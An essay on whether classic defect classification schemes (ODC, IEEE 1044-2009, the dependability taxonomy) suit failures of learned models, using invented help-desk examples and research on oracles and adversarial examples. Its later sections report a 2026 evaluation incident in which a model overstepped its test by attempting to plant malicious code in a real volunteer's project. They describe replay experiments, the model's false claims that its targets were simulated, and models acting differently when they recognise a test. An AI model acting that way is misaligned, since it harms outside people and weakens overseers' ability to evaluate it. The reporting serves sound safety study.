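# Do classic software defect classification schemes work for failures of learned models?

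## The classic schemes and what they assume

Defect classification means sorting software problems into standard categories so that engineers can count, compare and learn from them. Companies and standards bodies have written schemes for it since the 1980s. Engineers using these schemes usually record what went wrong, the location and type of its cause, and how much harm the problem did.

Engineers keep these records for three purposes, each with slightly different requirements. Process feedback needs many records. If design mistakes keep turning up in the final round of testing, the design needs another review, and a running count can reveal this before release. Root-cause analysis needs a close study of individual defects. A team asks what human mistake led to a defect, then changes how it works. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026) describes the aim as preventing recurring problems and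 not merely fixing them. Wagner, in *Defect Classification and Defect Types Revisited* (2008), notes that many engineers find this analysis elaborate and doubt that it is worth the effort. He presents classification as an attempt to keep the benefit with less effort. The third purpose is a shared vocabulary, so that two organisations can exchange defect data without first working out what each means by "bug".

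All the widely used schemes date from a time when people wrote a program's behaviour by hand. Many programs now contain parts that learn their behaviour from data, and how well the old categories fit those parts is an open question.

### How a learned model comes about

Take a help desk that receives several hundred e-mails a day and wants a program to pick out the urgent ones. Staff go through 10,000 old messages and label each one "urgent" or "routine"; these are the training data. A developer then chooses an architecture, which is the fixed form of the calculation. In this small case the program counts how often each of 5,000 common words occurs in a message, multiplies each count by a number belonging to that word, adds up the results together with one constant, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

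P(urgent) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀₀₀x₅₀₀₀))

The x's are the word counts. The w's and b are the weights, 5,001 numbers that start at small random values. The developer also needs an objective, a formula for how badly a set of weights performs. A common choice is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label the staff chose. The training code takes a batch of messages, works out which way to move each weight to lower the objective, moves it a small step that way, and repeats this thousands of times. The step size and the number of repetitions are settings. The random seed fixes the starting values and the order of the messages.

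The training pipeline consists of the data, objective, architecture, settings, random seed and training code. It produces a learned model, which is a part of a program whose behaviour comes from weights, or numbers fitted to data, rather than from rules that someone wrote. Large language models have far more weights and a more elaborate architecture, but their developers produce them by the same kind of fitting.

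Suppose the help desk tries the finished model on 1,000 more messages and it sorts 940 of them correctly. It marks one of the other sixty, "there is a smell of smoke in the server room", as routine. That is a wrong output, a single incorrect answer. Whether it is also a failure, an event in which the system does not deliver the required behaviour, depends on what the help desk required, since presumably nobody expected all 1,000 to be right. A programmer looking for the cause will find that the code counts words and multiplies correctly. None of the 5,001 numbers in the weights file is a slip in the way a mistyped constant is. The model may have marked the message routine because "smoke" occurred in two of the old messages, both about a barbecue.

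### Orthogonal Defect Classification

Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues at IBM introduced their scheme, ODC, in *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (1992). They meant it to fill a gap between two existing practices. Statistical reliability models treated all defects as alike and predicted how many were left, generally too late for a developer to do much. Causal analysis examined each defect in depth, which Chillarege, in *ODC for Process Measurement, Analysis and Control*, likened on a large project to "studying the ocean floor with a microscope". An ODC record takes a programmer about a dozen keystrokes and at most four minutes, so a project can make one for every defect.

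The scheme depends on an unusual definition of a defect. Chillarege observes that arguments about what counts as a defect tend never to end, because one can always trace the causes a step further back. He therefore starts from the repair. When something has gone wrong, "a change is necessary and that change is what I call a Defect". The change counts even if nobody makes it because they forgot or had no time. Since a change has to be a change from something, the definition requires the team to freeze a requirement, a design or a piece of code at some point, and Chillarege calls the frozen item a "record of intent". Any later change it needs is a defect, whether a test, an inspection or a customer revealed it.

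The central attribute of an ODC record is the defect type, which has eight possible values. The programmer who makes the correction chooses the type, and Chillarege and colleagues write that this choice "is implied by the eventual correction".

| Defect type | What the correction concerns |
|---|---|
| Function | A significant capability, an interface to users, products or hardware, or a global data structure; calls for a formal design change |
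| Assignment | A few lines of code, such as the initial value of a data structure |
| Interface | Interaction with other components, modules or device drivers through calls, control blocks or parameter lists |
| Checking | Program logic that fails to validate data or values before using them |
| Timing/serialization | Management of shared and real-time resources |
| Build/package/merge | Mistakes in library systems, change management or version control |
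| Documentation | Publications and maintenance notes |
| Algorithm | Efficiency or correctness of a task; the programmer reimplements an algorithm or local data structure without a design change |

With each type the programmer also notes whether something was missing or incorrect.

Chillarege and colleagues read the defect type from the fix. They considered asking the programmer where the problem came from, but rejected this because a question such as "where injected?" makes the programmer speculate about the whole development process, and the answers amount to an opinion survey. The fix is work the programmer has just finished, and there are only so many distinct things one can do when fixing a program. They add that this limit holds "given the programming paradigm", a qualification that matters for learned models.

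For the counts to work as a measurement, the types must meet four requirements. They must be orthogonal, meaning distinct and mutually exclusive, so that each defect has one evident type. They must keep the same meaning from design review to field use and from one product to the next, or nobody could compare the distributions. They must relate to stages of the process. A function defect, for example, points to high-level design even if it turns up in the last system test, and a timing defect points to low-level design. Finally, the types must form what Chillarege and colleagues call a spanning set, which means that together they can describe every part of the process. They concede that no one can guarantee this in advance. Their own list grew from five types to eight as they moved from a proof of concept to production. The first product they studied had no concurrency, for instance, so they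 had no reason to include a serialization type.

Their best-known illustration is an operating system component, several tens of thousands of lines long, in which testing uncovered about 800 defects. The researchers divided the testing into four periods and classified defects from each. When a project moves from design to coding to testing, the share of function defects should shrink over time. In this project it grew, and Chillarege puts it at between 10 and 20 percent in the first period, 25 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third, and 50 percent in the fourth. This trend suggested that the design needed a fresh review, whereas managers who saw only the total number of defects would have concluded that they needed more testers. A post-mortem supported that reading, since the project had slipped several releases, key people had left, and their successors were working to requirements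 that kept changing.

The case is a persuasive illustration but a weak test. The researchers classified the defects in hindsight and chose the component because they knew it had a difficult history, so the case doesn't show how often the same pattern would raise a false alarm in a healthy project. Wagner also reports a criticism by Stephen Kan, who wrote a textbook on software quality metrics. Kan argues that the link between defect types and project phases remains an open question, and that the distribution of defect types also depends on the company's processes and maturity.

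ODC's other main attribute is the trigger, the condition that allows a hidden defect to surface. A checking defect may sit unnoticed until the system has to recover from a crash, or until a customer runs it on new hardware. Engineers can often name the trigger as soon as they diagnose a problem, well before there is a fix. Triggers therefore measure the quality of testing and inspection, while defect types measure the quality of development. In an example from Chillarege and colleagues, boundary conditions were the dominant trigger for memory corruption defects in IBM's MVS operating system. Timing accounted for 12.4 percent of the classified reports, although engineers commonly believed it set off most of these defects in the field. Careful code inspection would therefore find more of the defects than tests on a wide range of hardware.

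IBM later added more attributes to ODC, including the work product that was fixed (the "target") and the impact on the customer. ODC's purpose has stayed the same. In *ODC Properties*, Chillarege (2010) argues that ODC differs from taxonomies that only describe defects because its classes together form a measurement system.

### IEEE 1044-2009

The *Standard Classification for Software Anomalies* (IEEE, 2010), numbered 1044-2009, replaced a 1993 edition. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that issues technical standards, has listed it as "Inactive-Reserved" since 5 March 2020. Standards get this status after ten years without a revision, so it lapsed rather than being rejected in a ballot. IEEE lists no active project to revise it.

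The 2009 revision focused mainly on vocabulary, separating terms such as error, fault, failure, flaw and glitch, which the earlier edition had treated as synonyms for "anomaly". IEEE defines an error as a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault as the manifestation of an error in software. A defect is an imperfection or deficiency in a work product that means the product "does not meet its requirements or specifications" and needs repair or replacement. A failure is an event in which a system or component does not perform a required function within specified limits. Every fault is a defect, but a defect that a reviewer removes from a design document before anyone runs the software never becomes a fault, because it never causes a failure.

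The standard keeps separate records for failures and defects. The defect record has eighteen attributes, including the asset and artifact that contain the defect, its severity, and the activities in which it was inserted and detected. Its "type" attribute looks like ODC's but works differently, naming the class of code or work product in which the defect sits, with sample values such as data, interface, logic and syntax. A companion attribute, "mode", records whether something is wrong, missing or extra. The failure record has twenty attributes. Most describe circumstances, such as the environment, the configuration, and who observed the failure and when, but one refers to the defect "asserted to be the cause". An organisation that adopts the standard must record all the attributes but may choose its own values for them.

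In the standard's diagram of how records connect, one fault may cause many failures, but each failure links to at most one fault. A failure may also have no linked fault, and the sample values for closing a failure report include "cause unknown", for cases in which the symptoms stopped and nobody found a cause. The standard does not cover problems as users experience them, corrective actions, or the human errors behind faults.

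### The dependability taxonomy

The taxonomy of Algirdas Avižienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr grew out of work on fault-tolerant computing and later took in computer security, so it has to cover failures caused by cosmic rays or saboteurs as well as by programmers. Their paper *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The failure of one component can in turn be a fault for the system around it.

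The definition of "error" here conflicts with IEEE's, in which an error is something a person does. "Wrong output" is a better term for a model's single incorrect answer.

The phrase "adjudged or hypothesized" makes the fault partly a matter of decision. In *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of slides on the same taxonomy, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell call the notion of a fault a "facility for stopping recursion". One can always ask what caused the cause, and naming a fault settles where the inquiry stops. Chillarege saw the same regress and stopped it at the repair, whereas Avižienis and colleagues leave the stopping point to the investigator's judgment.

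They also note that a service can fail either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification "did not adequately describe the system function". In the second case the system meets its specification, but users find the result unacceptable, and the fault is in the specification. People often recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences. Failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and identifying them may take judgment.

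The taxonomy classifies faults from eight viewpoints, each with two values:

- phase of creation: development or operation
- system boundary: internal or external
- phenomenological cause: natural or human-made
- dimension: hardware or software
- objective: malicious or non-malicious
- intent: deliberate or non-deliberate
- capability: accidental, or due to incompetence
- persistence: permanent or transient

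Eight two-valued viewpoints give 256 possible combinations. Many make no sense (a fault caused by a cosmic ray cannot be deliberate, for example), and Avižienis and colleagues identify 31 as likely. Their counterpart to ODC's trigger is the activation pattern, the input that makes a dormant fault active. They observe that most faults left in large programs after testing are elusive, meaning that they become active only under combinations of internal state and external requests so rare that engineers struggle to reproduce them.

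### Other schemes, and how much use they get

Two other schemes appear often in the literature. Boris Beizer, a writer on software testing, arranged bugs in a hierarchy of increasingly fine categories. According to Planit's *Crouching Tester Hidden Defect*, his survey of the industry attributed 25 percent of bugs to code structure, 24 percent to requirements and specifications, and 22 percent to data. Hewlett-Packard's scheme dates from 1986. *A Comparison of IBM's Orthogonal Defect Classification to Hewlett Packard's Defect Origins* (Huber, 1999) describes its three parts: the origin is the first activity in which someone could have prevented the defect, the type is the area within that origin responsible for it, and the mode is missing, unclear, wrong, changed or "better way".

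None of these schemes became routine across the industry. Wagner found in 2008 that most projects recorded only impact or severity, that there were few reports of anyone applying the IEEE standard, and that general defect types needed adapting to each domain. Researchers still use ODC, though they often modify or replace it. *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes* (2025) notes that some have built their own taxonomies because of ODC's limitations for modern software. Alannsary (2026), in *A Defect Classification Framework for AI-Based Software Systems (AIODC)*, extends ODC with attributes for data, learning and "thinking".

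### One bug under three schemes

One of IEEE's worked examples is a useful test case. During a customer's qualification testing, a tester notices that some on-screen text is black, but the requirements call for blue. The cause is a constant in the file Cdisplay.c that holds the colour code 000000 instead of 0000FF. IEEE's entries come from its own classification of the case, and the entries for the other two schemes are based on their published definitions.

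| | ODC | IEEE | Avižienis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Trigger: an ordinary test of the display, with no unusual load or configuration | Failure "wrong color font", severity minor | Content failure; no warning signal; the same for all users; minor |
| Cause | A necessary change to one value in the code | Defect in Cdisplay.c, inserted during coding | Internal software fault, human-made during development, permanent |
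| Kind | Assignment, incorrect | Data, wrong | Non-malicious and non-deliberate; accidental or due to incompetence |

The three descriptions are compatible, and each serves a different purpose. A manager using ODC would notice that an assignment defect had reached the customer when code inspection or unit testing should have caught it. A single case means little, but thirty of them would be a reason to doubt the inspections. The IEEE record has the most detail about the individual case and would let a colleague find the file years later. The dependability taxonomy is the coarsest of the three on ordinary code. It puts an unchecked buffer, a well-known security hole, under the same headings as this harmless colour constant, whereas ODC would classify the buffer as a checking defect and IEEE's sample values would make it a logic defect.

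### Five premises

This easy classification depends on five premises, all of which the colour constant satisfies. The schemes themselves vary in how much they depend on these premises, and Avižienis and colleagues reject one outright.

*A requirement separates failure from correct behaviour.* In the text colour example, that requirement is section 4.2.1.3. The IEEE scheme makes this assumption most strongly. It defines a failure as missing "specified limits" and requires an organisation to name the reference standard it uses to decide what counts as a failure. ODC requires only a frozen record of intent and agreement that something has to change, which a team can reach without citing a specific clause. Avižienis and colleagues define failure relative to the system's function and allow that the written description of that function may be wrong, so in their taxonomy a requirement is evidence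 about whether the system failed, but not conclusive evidence.

IEEE's data model assumes that each failure has one fault, though that fault may be unknown. ODC doesn't need this assumption because the programmer classifies changes, so a failure that requires three changes yields three defects. Chillarege notes that the reports IBM opened for field problems could cover more than one fault, but treats report and fault as the same thing for simplicity. Avižienis and colleagues reject the assumption, writing that system failures often turn out on later examination to stem from several coexisting faults.

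*The fault sits in an identifiable work product.* IEEE defines a defect as a deficiency in a work product and requires the record to name the artifact. ODC's focus on changes implies the same assumption, since every change is a change to something, and Chillarege lists "artifact based" among the scheme's properties. Freie Universität Berlin's *On Defect Taxonomies* is especially strict, defining a defect as a document's deviation from the most similar correct document. For Cdisplay.c, that correct document is easy to produce because it differs in two characters. Avižienis and colleagues ask only whether a fault lies inside or outside the system boundary, so an external fault, such as an operator's mistake, need not be in any work product.

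Even in hand-written code, a defect's location depends on how the scheme defines it. At Hewlett-Packard, 22 engineers used ODC to classify 93 high-priority defects in the firmware of a LaserJet printer, and Huber later reports 85 from the same set under the company's own scheme. ODC's target, which records where the fix was made, placed 86 percent of the defects in the code. Hewlett-Packard's origin, which records where the defect could first have been prevented, placed 63 percent in design and only 29 percent in code. The second classification took place after the workshop and covered slightly fewer defects, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Huber plausibly attributes it to programmers patching code to fix problems that better design would have avoided.

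Only ODC assumes that the fix shows what kind of defect it was. IEEE excludes corrective actions from its scope, and in one of its worked examples, a login screen without a password field, the defect has the type "interface" while it is still open and no corrected version exists. Avižienis and colleagues classify by origin and intent, which a repair may not reveal. Even ODC users do not always wait for the fix. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a comparison of human-written and AI-generated code, maps ODC's types onto the rules of automatic code checkers (350 rules for Python, 226 for Java and 258 for C), so each warning has a type before anyone corrects the code. This is practical for large samples, but it gives up classifying by the fix, which Chillarege and colleagues relied on to keep opinion out of the data.

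*The categories are exclusive, complete and repeatable.* ODC depends on all three properties, because its distributions are meaningless if a defect could just as well go under another type or under none. Vallespir, Grazioli and Herbert, in *A Framework to Evaluate Defect Taxonomies*, compared six schemes on such properties. They judged the values of ODC, Hewlett-Packard's scheme and the 1993 IEEE edition to be mutually exclusive, but not those of Beizer's scheme. They rated only Beizer's scheme complete without qualification, because it has a category for "others"; they judged the rest only apparently complete. They based these ratings on an analysis of the schemes, not on trials in which people classified defects. The 2009 edition of the IEEE standard also has an "other" type, and it lets each organisation decide how to resolve disagreements. Avižienis and colleagues claim neither completeness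 nor easy repeatability. They expect that more combinations of fault classes may be identified, and they think that distinguishing incompetence from accident may require a board of inquiry or a court.

Repeatability is the one property in this group that an experiment can measure directly, as researchers have since done for ODC. Two people classify the same defects independently, and the usual statistic for their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance alone would give:

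κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned categories at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two engineers sort 100 defects into "function" and "other", and each puts 20 under "function". By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of the cases. If they agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, so 84 percent agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

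## Failures, triggers and severity when requirements are statistical

The wrong text colour was easy to classify because a numbered clause in the requirements called for blue. The help desk cannot write a clause for every e-mail it will receive next year. It can only specify what share the model should sort correctly, which changes what counts as a failure.

### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any procedure that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining one. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) define an oracle as a function that takes a record of the tester's actions and the system's responses and returns true or false, though it may leave some cases undecided. They compare it with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. A real oracle is sound if everything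 it accepts is acceptable and complete if it accepts everything acceptable, but in general it cannot be both.

Ordinary software has this problem too. Barr and colleagues observe that most testers in industry have no formal specification and must check outputs by hand. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume a single ground truth, because one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. The problem is worse for learned models because, as Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Learning Testing*, people build them to answer questions that nobody has answered before. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2026) still lists the oracle problem as a central challenge for machine learning components.

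The help desk does have an oracle of sorts, namely staff who read the messages, but they are slow and sometimes wrong. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the model sorts 96 percent of messages correctly and that staff mislabel 3 percent, independently of the model's mistakes. Model and staff then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.932

Errors in the test labels could make a model that meets a 95 percent requirement appear to miss it. Such errors are easy to overlook because, as *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) remarks, every test run uses the oracle without testing it. Using a language model as the oracle doesn't remove the problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, found 44 that had observed such oracles asserting behaviour the system did not have. Oracles too loose to catch the faults they should were reported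 in 38 studies and overly strict ones in only 11, although these counts may not reflect how often each problem occurs.

### What "95 percent correct" requires

Suppose the help desk writes, "The model shall sort at least 95 percent of messages correctly." All figures in this example are invented. The first model sorted 940 of 1,000 test messages correctly and marked the report of smoke in the server room as routine. That wrong output is not a failure by itself, because the requirement allows 50 wrong outputs per 1,000. The total of 60 exceeds that limit but is weak evidence of a failure, because a model with a long-run rate of exactly 95 percent would get 60 or more wrong in about 9 percent of samples this size.

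The help desk retrains the model and tests it on 1,000 fresh messages, some of them in Polish.

| Messages | Number | Correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 880 | 97.8% |
| Polish | 100 | 80 | 80.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 960 | 96.0% |

The model now meets the requirement, yet it sends one Polish message in five to the wrong queue. Chance is not a plausible explanation. If the model's true accuracy on Polish messages were 95 percent, fewer than one in a million samples of a hundred messages would contain twenty or more errors. With two errors in only ten Polish messages, the observed accuracy would still be 80 percent, but a model with a true accuracy of 95 percent would do that badly about 9 percent of the time.

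Whether the result for Polish is a failure depends on which requirement the help desk applies. Under IEEE's definition, nothing has failed, because the overall rate is the only specified limit. Avižienis and colleagues judge a system by its function, so under their definition the Polish-speaking staff have received incorrect service, and the fault is in the written requirement, which omits them. The second reading seems better, because a program can meet a single overall rate without identifying any urgent messages. If 50 of the 1,000 messages are urgent, a program that marks everything "routine" is 95 percent correct and meets the requirement.

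An overall rate also doesn't show whether the system made a mistake that should never happen. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) stresses that even one unforeseen mistake can have dramatic consequences in safety-critical uses. The help desk could add a rule that every report of smoke, fire or gas must go to the urgent queue. The misrouted smoke message would then be a failure in the ordinary sense, whatever the overall rate. Because a system can have both statistical and absolute requirements, a failure record has to name the requirement that the system missed. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) argues that engineers still lack a systematic process for modelling and reasoning about requirements for machine learning systems.

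### Definitions of a machine learning bug

Zhang and colleagues define a machine learning bug as "any imperfection in a machine learning item" that makes actual conditions differ from the required ones. They adapted a standard definition of a software bug by replacing "computer program" with "machine learning item". The imperfection may be in the data, the learning program, or the framework (the library that supplies the training algorithms), but they do not list the weights. A bug in this sense is a cause, much like a defect in the IEEE standard, and the required condition may be either a rate or a single correct answer.

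Researchers often apply the definition to single answers. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) note in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* that, for a classifier, the definition then covers any mismatch between the model's prediction and the true label. They object that a learned model need not always be correct, so bugs are tolerable while their proportion stays "within a given statistical envelope". They also point out that a misclassified input has many near-identical neighbours that the model gets wrong in the same way, so a long list of bugs may reflect a single weakness.

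They propose to solve this by changing the definition of testing rather than the definition of a bug. Testing would mean revealing or engineering bugs that someone can use to improve the model. They then examined 30 studies from leading software engineering venues and found that 21 improved none of the requirements they considered, although 19 of those 21 generated new test inputs.

Ghamizi and colleagues are right that a count of wrong outputs is not very informative by itself. But their revision still uses "bug" for one wrong output, which moves the word from the cause to the effect. An engineer who reports "forty bugs" in the retrained help desk model has counted forty wrong outputs, which may have one cause, forty causes, or no cause that anyone can identify. The emphasis on usefulness is also a problem, because nobody knows whether a wrong output will help improve a model until after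 retraining.

The 2004 dependability taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues contains a concept that fits better. It distinguishes a service failure, a single deviation from correct service, from a dependability failure, which occurs when a system suffers service failures "more frequently or more severely than acceptable". The parties agree on acceptable frequencies and severities for a given environment of use in a dependability specification. Such requirements were common long before learned models. The contract for a planned American air traffic control system first allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, and a new contract in 1994 relaxed the limit to five minutes.

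The taxonomy also covers the Polish messages. Avižienis and colleagues allow for faults in the dependability specification, including omissions in its description of the environment of use. If the help desk forgot to specify that some staff write in Polish, an engineer can record that omission as a specification fault without inspecting the model's internals.

The fit is not perfect. A dependability failure consists of service failures, so each of the forty wrong outputs would count as a small failure, even those the help desk agreed to tolerate. It is clearer to call them wrong outputs and reserve "failure" for a breach of a requirement. A rate also doesn't go wrong at a particular moment. IEEE's failure record includes when someone observed the failure, but a record of a missed rate needs the sample, period and population the rate came from.

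### The dispute over adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. A model may classify an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, even though the dog looks the same to a person. Researchers have argued for years about whether such cases are bugs.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that images contain many useful but non-robust features, that models learn them because they predict the label, and that adversaries exploit them. A feature here is any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, so that E[y·f(x)] > 0. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an adversary makes the worst small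 change δ to each input, so that E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust.

They supported this with two constructed datasets. For the first, they took a model trained to resist small changes and rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that model used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a classifier with good accuracy and considerable resistance to attack. For the second, they altered each image slightly so that an ordinary model classified it as a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. Nearly all the labels in this dataset look wrong to a person. Yet a new model trained on it correctly classified about 63 percent of the unaltered test images in CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class collection where guessing would give 10 percent, so the small alterations must have carried information that holds for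 real images.

Preetum Nakkiran replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), part of a discussion organised by the online journal Distill. He constructed alterations that fooled one model but did not carry over to others, and showed that they did not teach a new model to recognise real images. He also designed a classification problem with no useful non-robust features, on which ordinary training still produced vulnerable models. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such adversarial examples exist. Their thesis required only that some adversarial examples come from features, and they took the fact that Nakkiran's examples did not carry over to other models as further support for it.

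Later work has not settled the matter. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features that help a classifier trained on labels are much less useful to models trained without labels. They concluded that these features are less like real properties of the data than Ilyas and colleagues had suggested. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) proposed another mechanism, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. In small models, they found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other.

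These researchers are all arguing about causes. They use "bug" for an accident of training, such as a quirk that comes from having too few examples, and "feature" for a real pattern in the data. Without settling the cause, they can still record that a model labeled a dog as a cat after a change no person could see. If the model's users require robustness to changes of that size, the wrong label is a failure whatever its cause. If they require only accuracy on ordinary photographs, a model that relies on non-robust features may be meeting their requirements. The required condition in Zhang and colleagues' definition is therefore more useful than the imperfection for identifying the failure.

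### Triggers

In practice, engineers find triggers by changing the conditions and watching what happens. This requires a way to recognise failures but not knowledge of their cause, even though ODC's trigger and the activation pattern of Avižienis and colleagues, read strictly, both presuppose a hidden fault. For a learned model, a trigger can be any condition that raises the rate of failures or wrong outputs when everything else stays the same. The rate may rise without reaching one, whereas in ordinary code it often jumps from zero to one.

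In the help desk example, the rate of wrong outputs is 2.2 percent for English messages and 20 percent for Polish ones. Polish is therefore a candidate trigger, but perhaps most of the Polish messages come from one warehouse and its jargon is the trigger instead. The help desk could translate the hundred Polish messages into English and run them again. If the rate stays at 20 percent, the language was not the trigger.

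Behavioural test suites make such comparisons systematic. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced one for language software in *Beyond Accuracy*, called CheckList, which has three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers, such as twenty plainly worded reports of a burst pipe. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as a different sender's name, and checks that the answer stays the same. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer a certain way. For example, adding "people are trapped" must not lower the urgency assigned to a message. The last two kinds ease the oracle problem because the tester needs to know only how two answers should relate, not which is right. Barr and colleagues call this idea metamorphic testing and describe it as one way to build a partial oracle.

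A test suite covers only conditions that somebody thought of. Other methods search for failing subgroups automatically. This is worthwhile because the mistakes of learned models are usually not random, according to *Planning for Mistakes*, which gives the example of a model in a driverless train that detects adults on the track but misses children. *Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), describes a method that groups images by meaning and looks for groups in which the model does badly. In a trial on 1,235 subgroups that the researchers already knew to be problematic, it found 36 percent, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that no failing subgroups exist. Searching also produces false alarms. A team that checks 200 subgroups at the usual 5 percent significance level should expect about ten to look bad by chance,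 so it has to retest the subgroups it finds on new data.

The concept of a trigger therefore applies to learned models, but ODC's list of triggers does not. That list can be short because ODC's triggers correspond to testing activities. A language, a turn of phrase or a faint pattern of pixels may trigger a learned model's failure, and nobody has a comparable list of such triggers.

### Replays of a failed test

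The most informative recent attempt to find a trigger followed an accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the cybersecurity skills of several language models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the models had access to the open internet and testers had switched off some safety filters. One of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs it took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a real project run by a volunteer outside the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

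During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. One hypothesis was that this false belief, if it was one, had triggered the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to sixteen pieces of information stating or suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying all the responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the maintainer was real and whether an attack was within the scope of the test.

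After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it still attacked in every run, even with all sixteen additions. After the researchers added a section explicitly instructing it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percent, but the drop from attacking in every run is clear.

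Supplying the missing information about the maintainer made no difference, so its absence was not the trigger. The lack of an explicit prohibition comes closer, because adding one stopped most of the attacks. The model's claims that its targets were simulated may also have played a part, since it sometimes kept making them against the evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favours finishing the task, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as indirect. They could measure how a condition affected the failure without knowing the failure's cause.

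The replays also show why a trigger record must include the starting point. The attack rate was 100 percent in the replays and 21 percent in the original test, counting every run with unsanctioned actions. The replays began when Mythos 5 was already about to attack, whereas each original run began with the task, so neither figure is the model's general failure rate.

### Effect and severity

The effect of a failure is the easiest of these attributes to carry over. Besides its consequences, Avižienis and colleagues describe a failure by whether its content or timing was wrong, whether the system gave a warning, and whether all users experienced it alike. In the smoke message example, the content was wrong and the system gave no warning. An engineer can record all of these details without knowing why the model marked the message as routine.

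Severity depends on consequences as well. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor if its harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude greater. They note that engineers generally attach a maximum acceptable probability to each level, which suits a statistical requirement. The help desk might allow 5 percent of routine messages to go to the urgent queue, 1 percent of urgent messages to go to the routine queue, and 1 in 10,000 safety reports to be misrouted. These limits are again invented.

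The last limit is hard to check. If a tester sees no failures in n independent cases, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95 percent confidence. To show that the model loses fewer than 1 in 10,000 safety reports, the help desk would need about 30,000 of them with no misses. At one report a week, this would take more than 570 years. In hand-written code, a reviewer might instead read the rule that handles the word "smoke". The severity scale works for both kinds of program, but for a learned model there is the least evidence about the most severe failures.

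In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks and used a five-stage severity scale they had devised, which runs from investigating an outside party to trying to deliver malicious code to it. All eight models often reached the first stage, which affects nobody outside the test. Mythos 5 reached the last stage in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the other six in 0 to 8 percent. Counting only the runs with any suspicious step would have hidden most of this difference.

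Since the tasks were simulated, no run caused actual harm, and the stages measure what a model tried to do. A failure record for such systems needs to include both actual and potential harm, and should probably cover near misses too. When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, the reason in its written reasoning was usually a practical obstacle. For Anthropic's later model Opus 5, the reason was usually that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Both outcomes count as "no failure", but a model that stopped because of an obstacle may attack once the obstacle is gone.

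Even the low rates need care, because being tested can change a model's behaviour. Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic's newer models did so far more often and attacked less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real and how much came from the models recognising the test. A test may also make a model attack more than it otherwise would. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet. Anthropic met the same problem when it replayed a separate incident with two newer models. They took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

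## Classic schemes applied to bugs in machine learning programs

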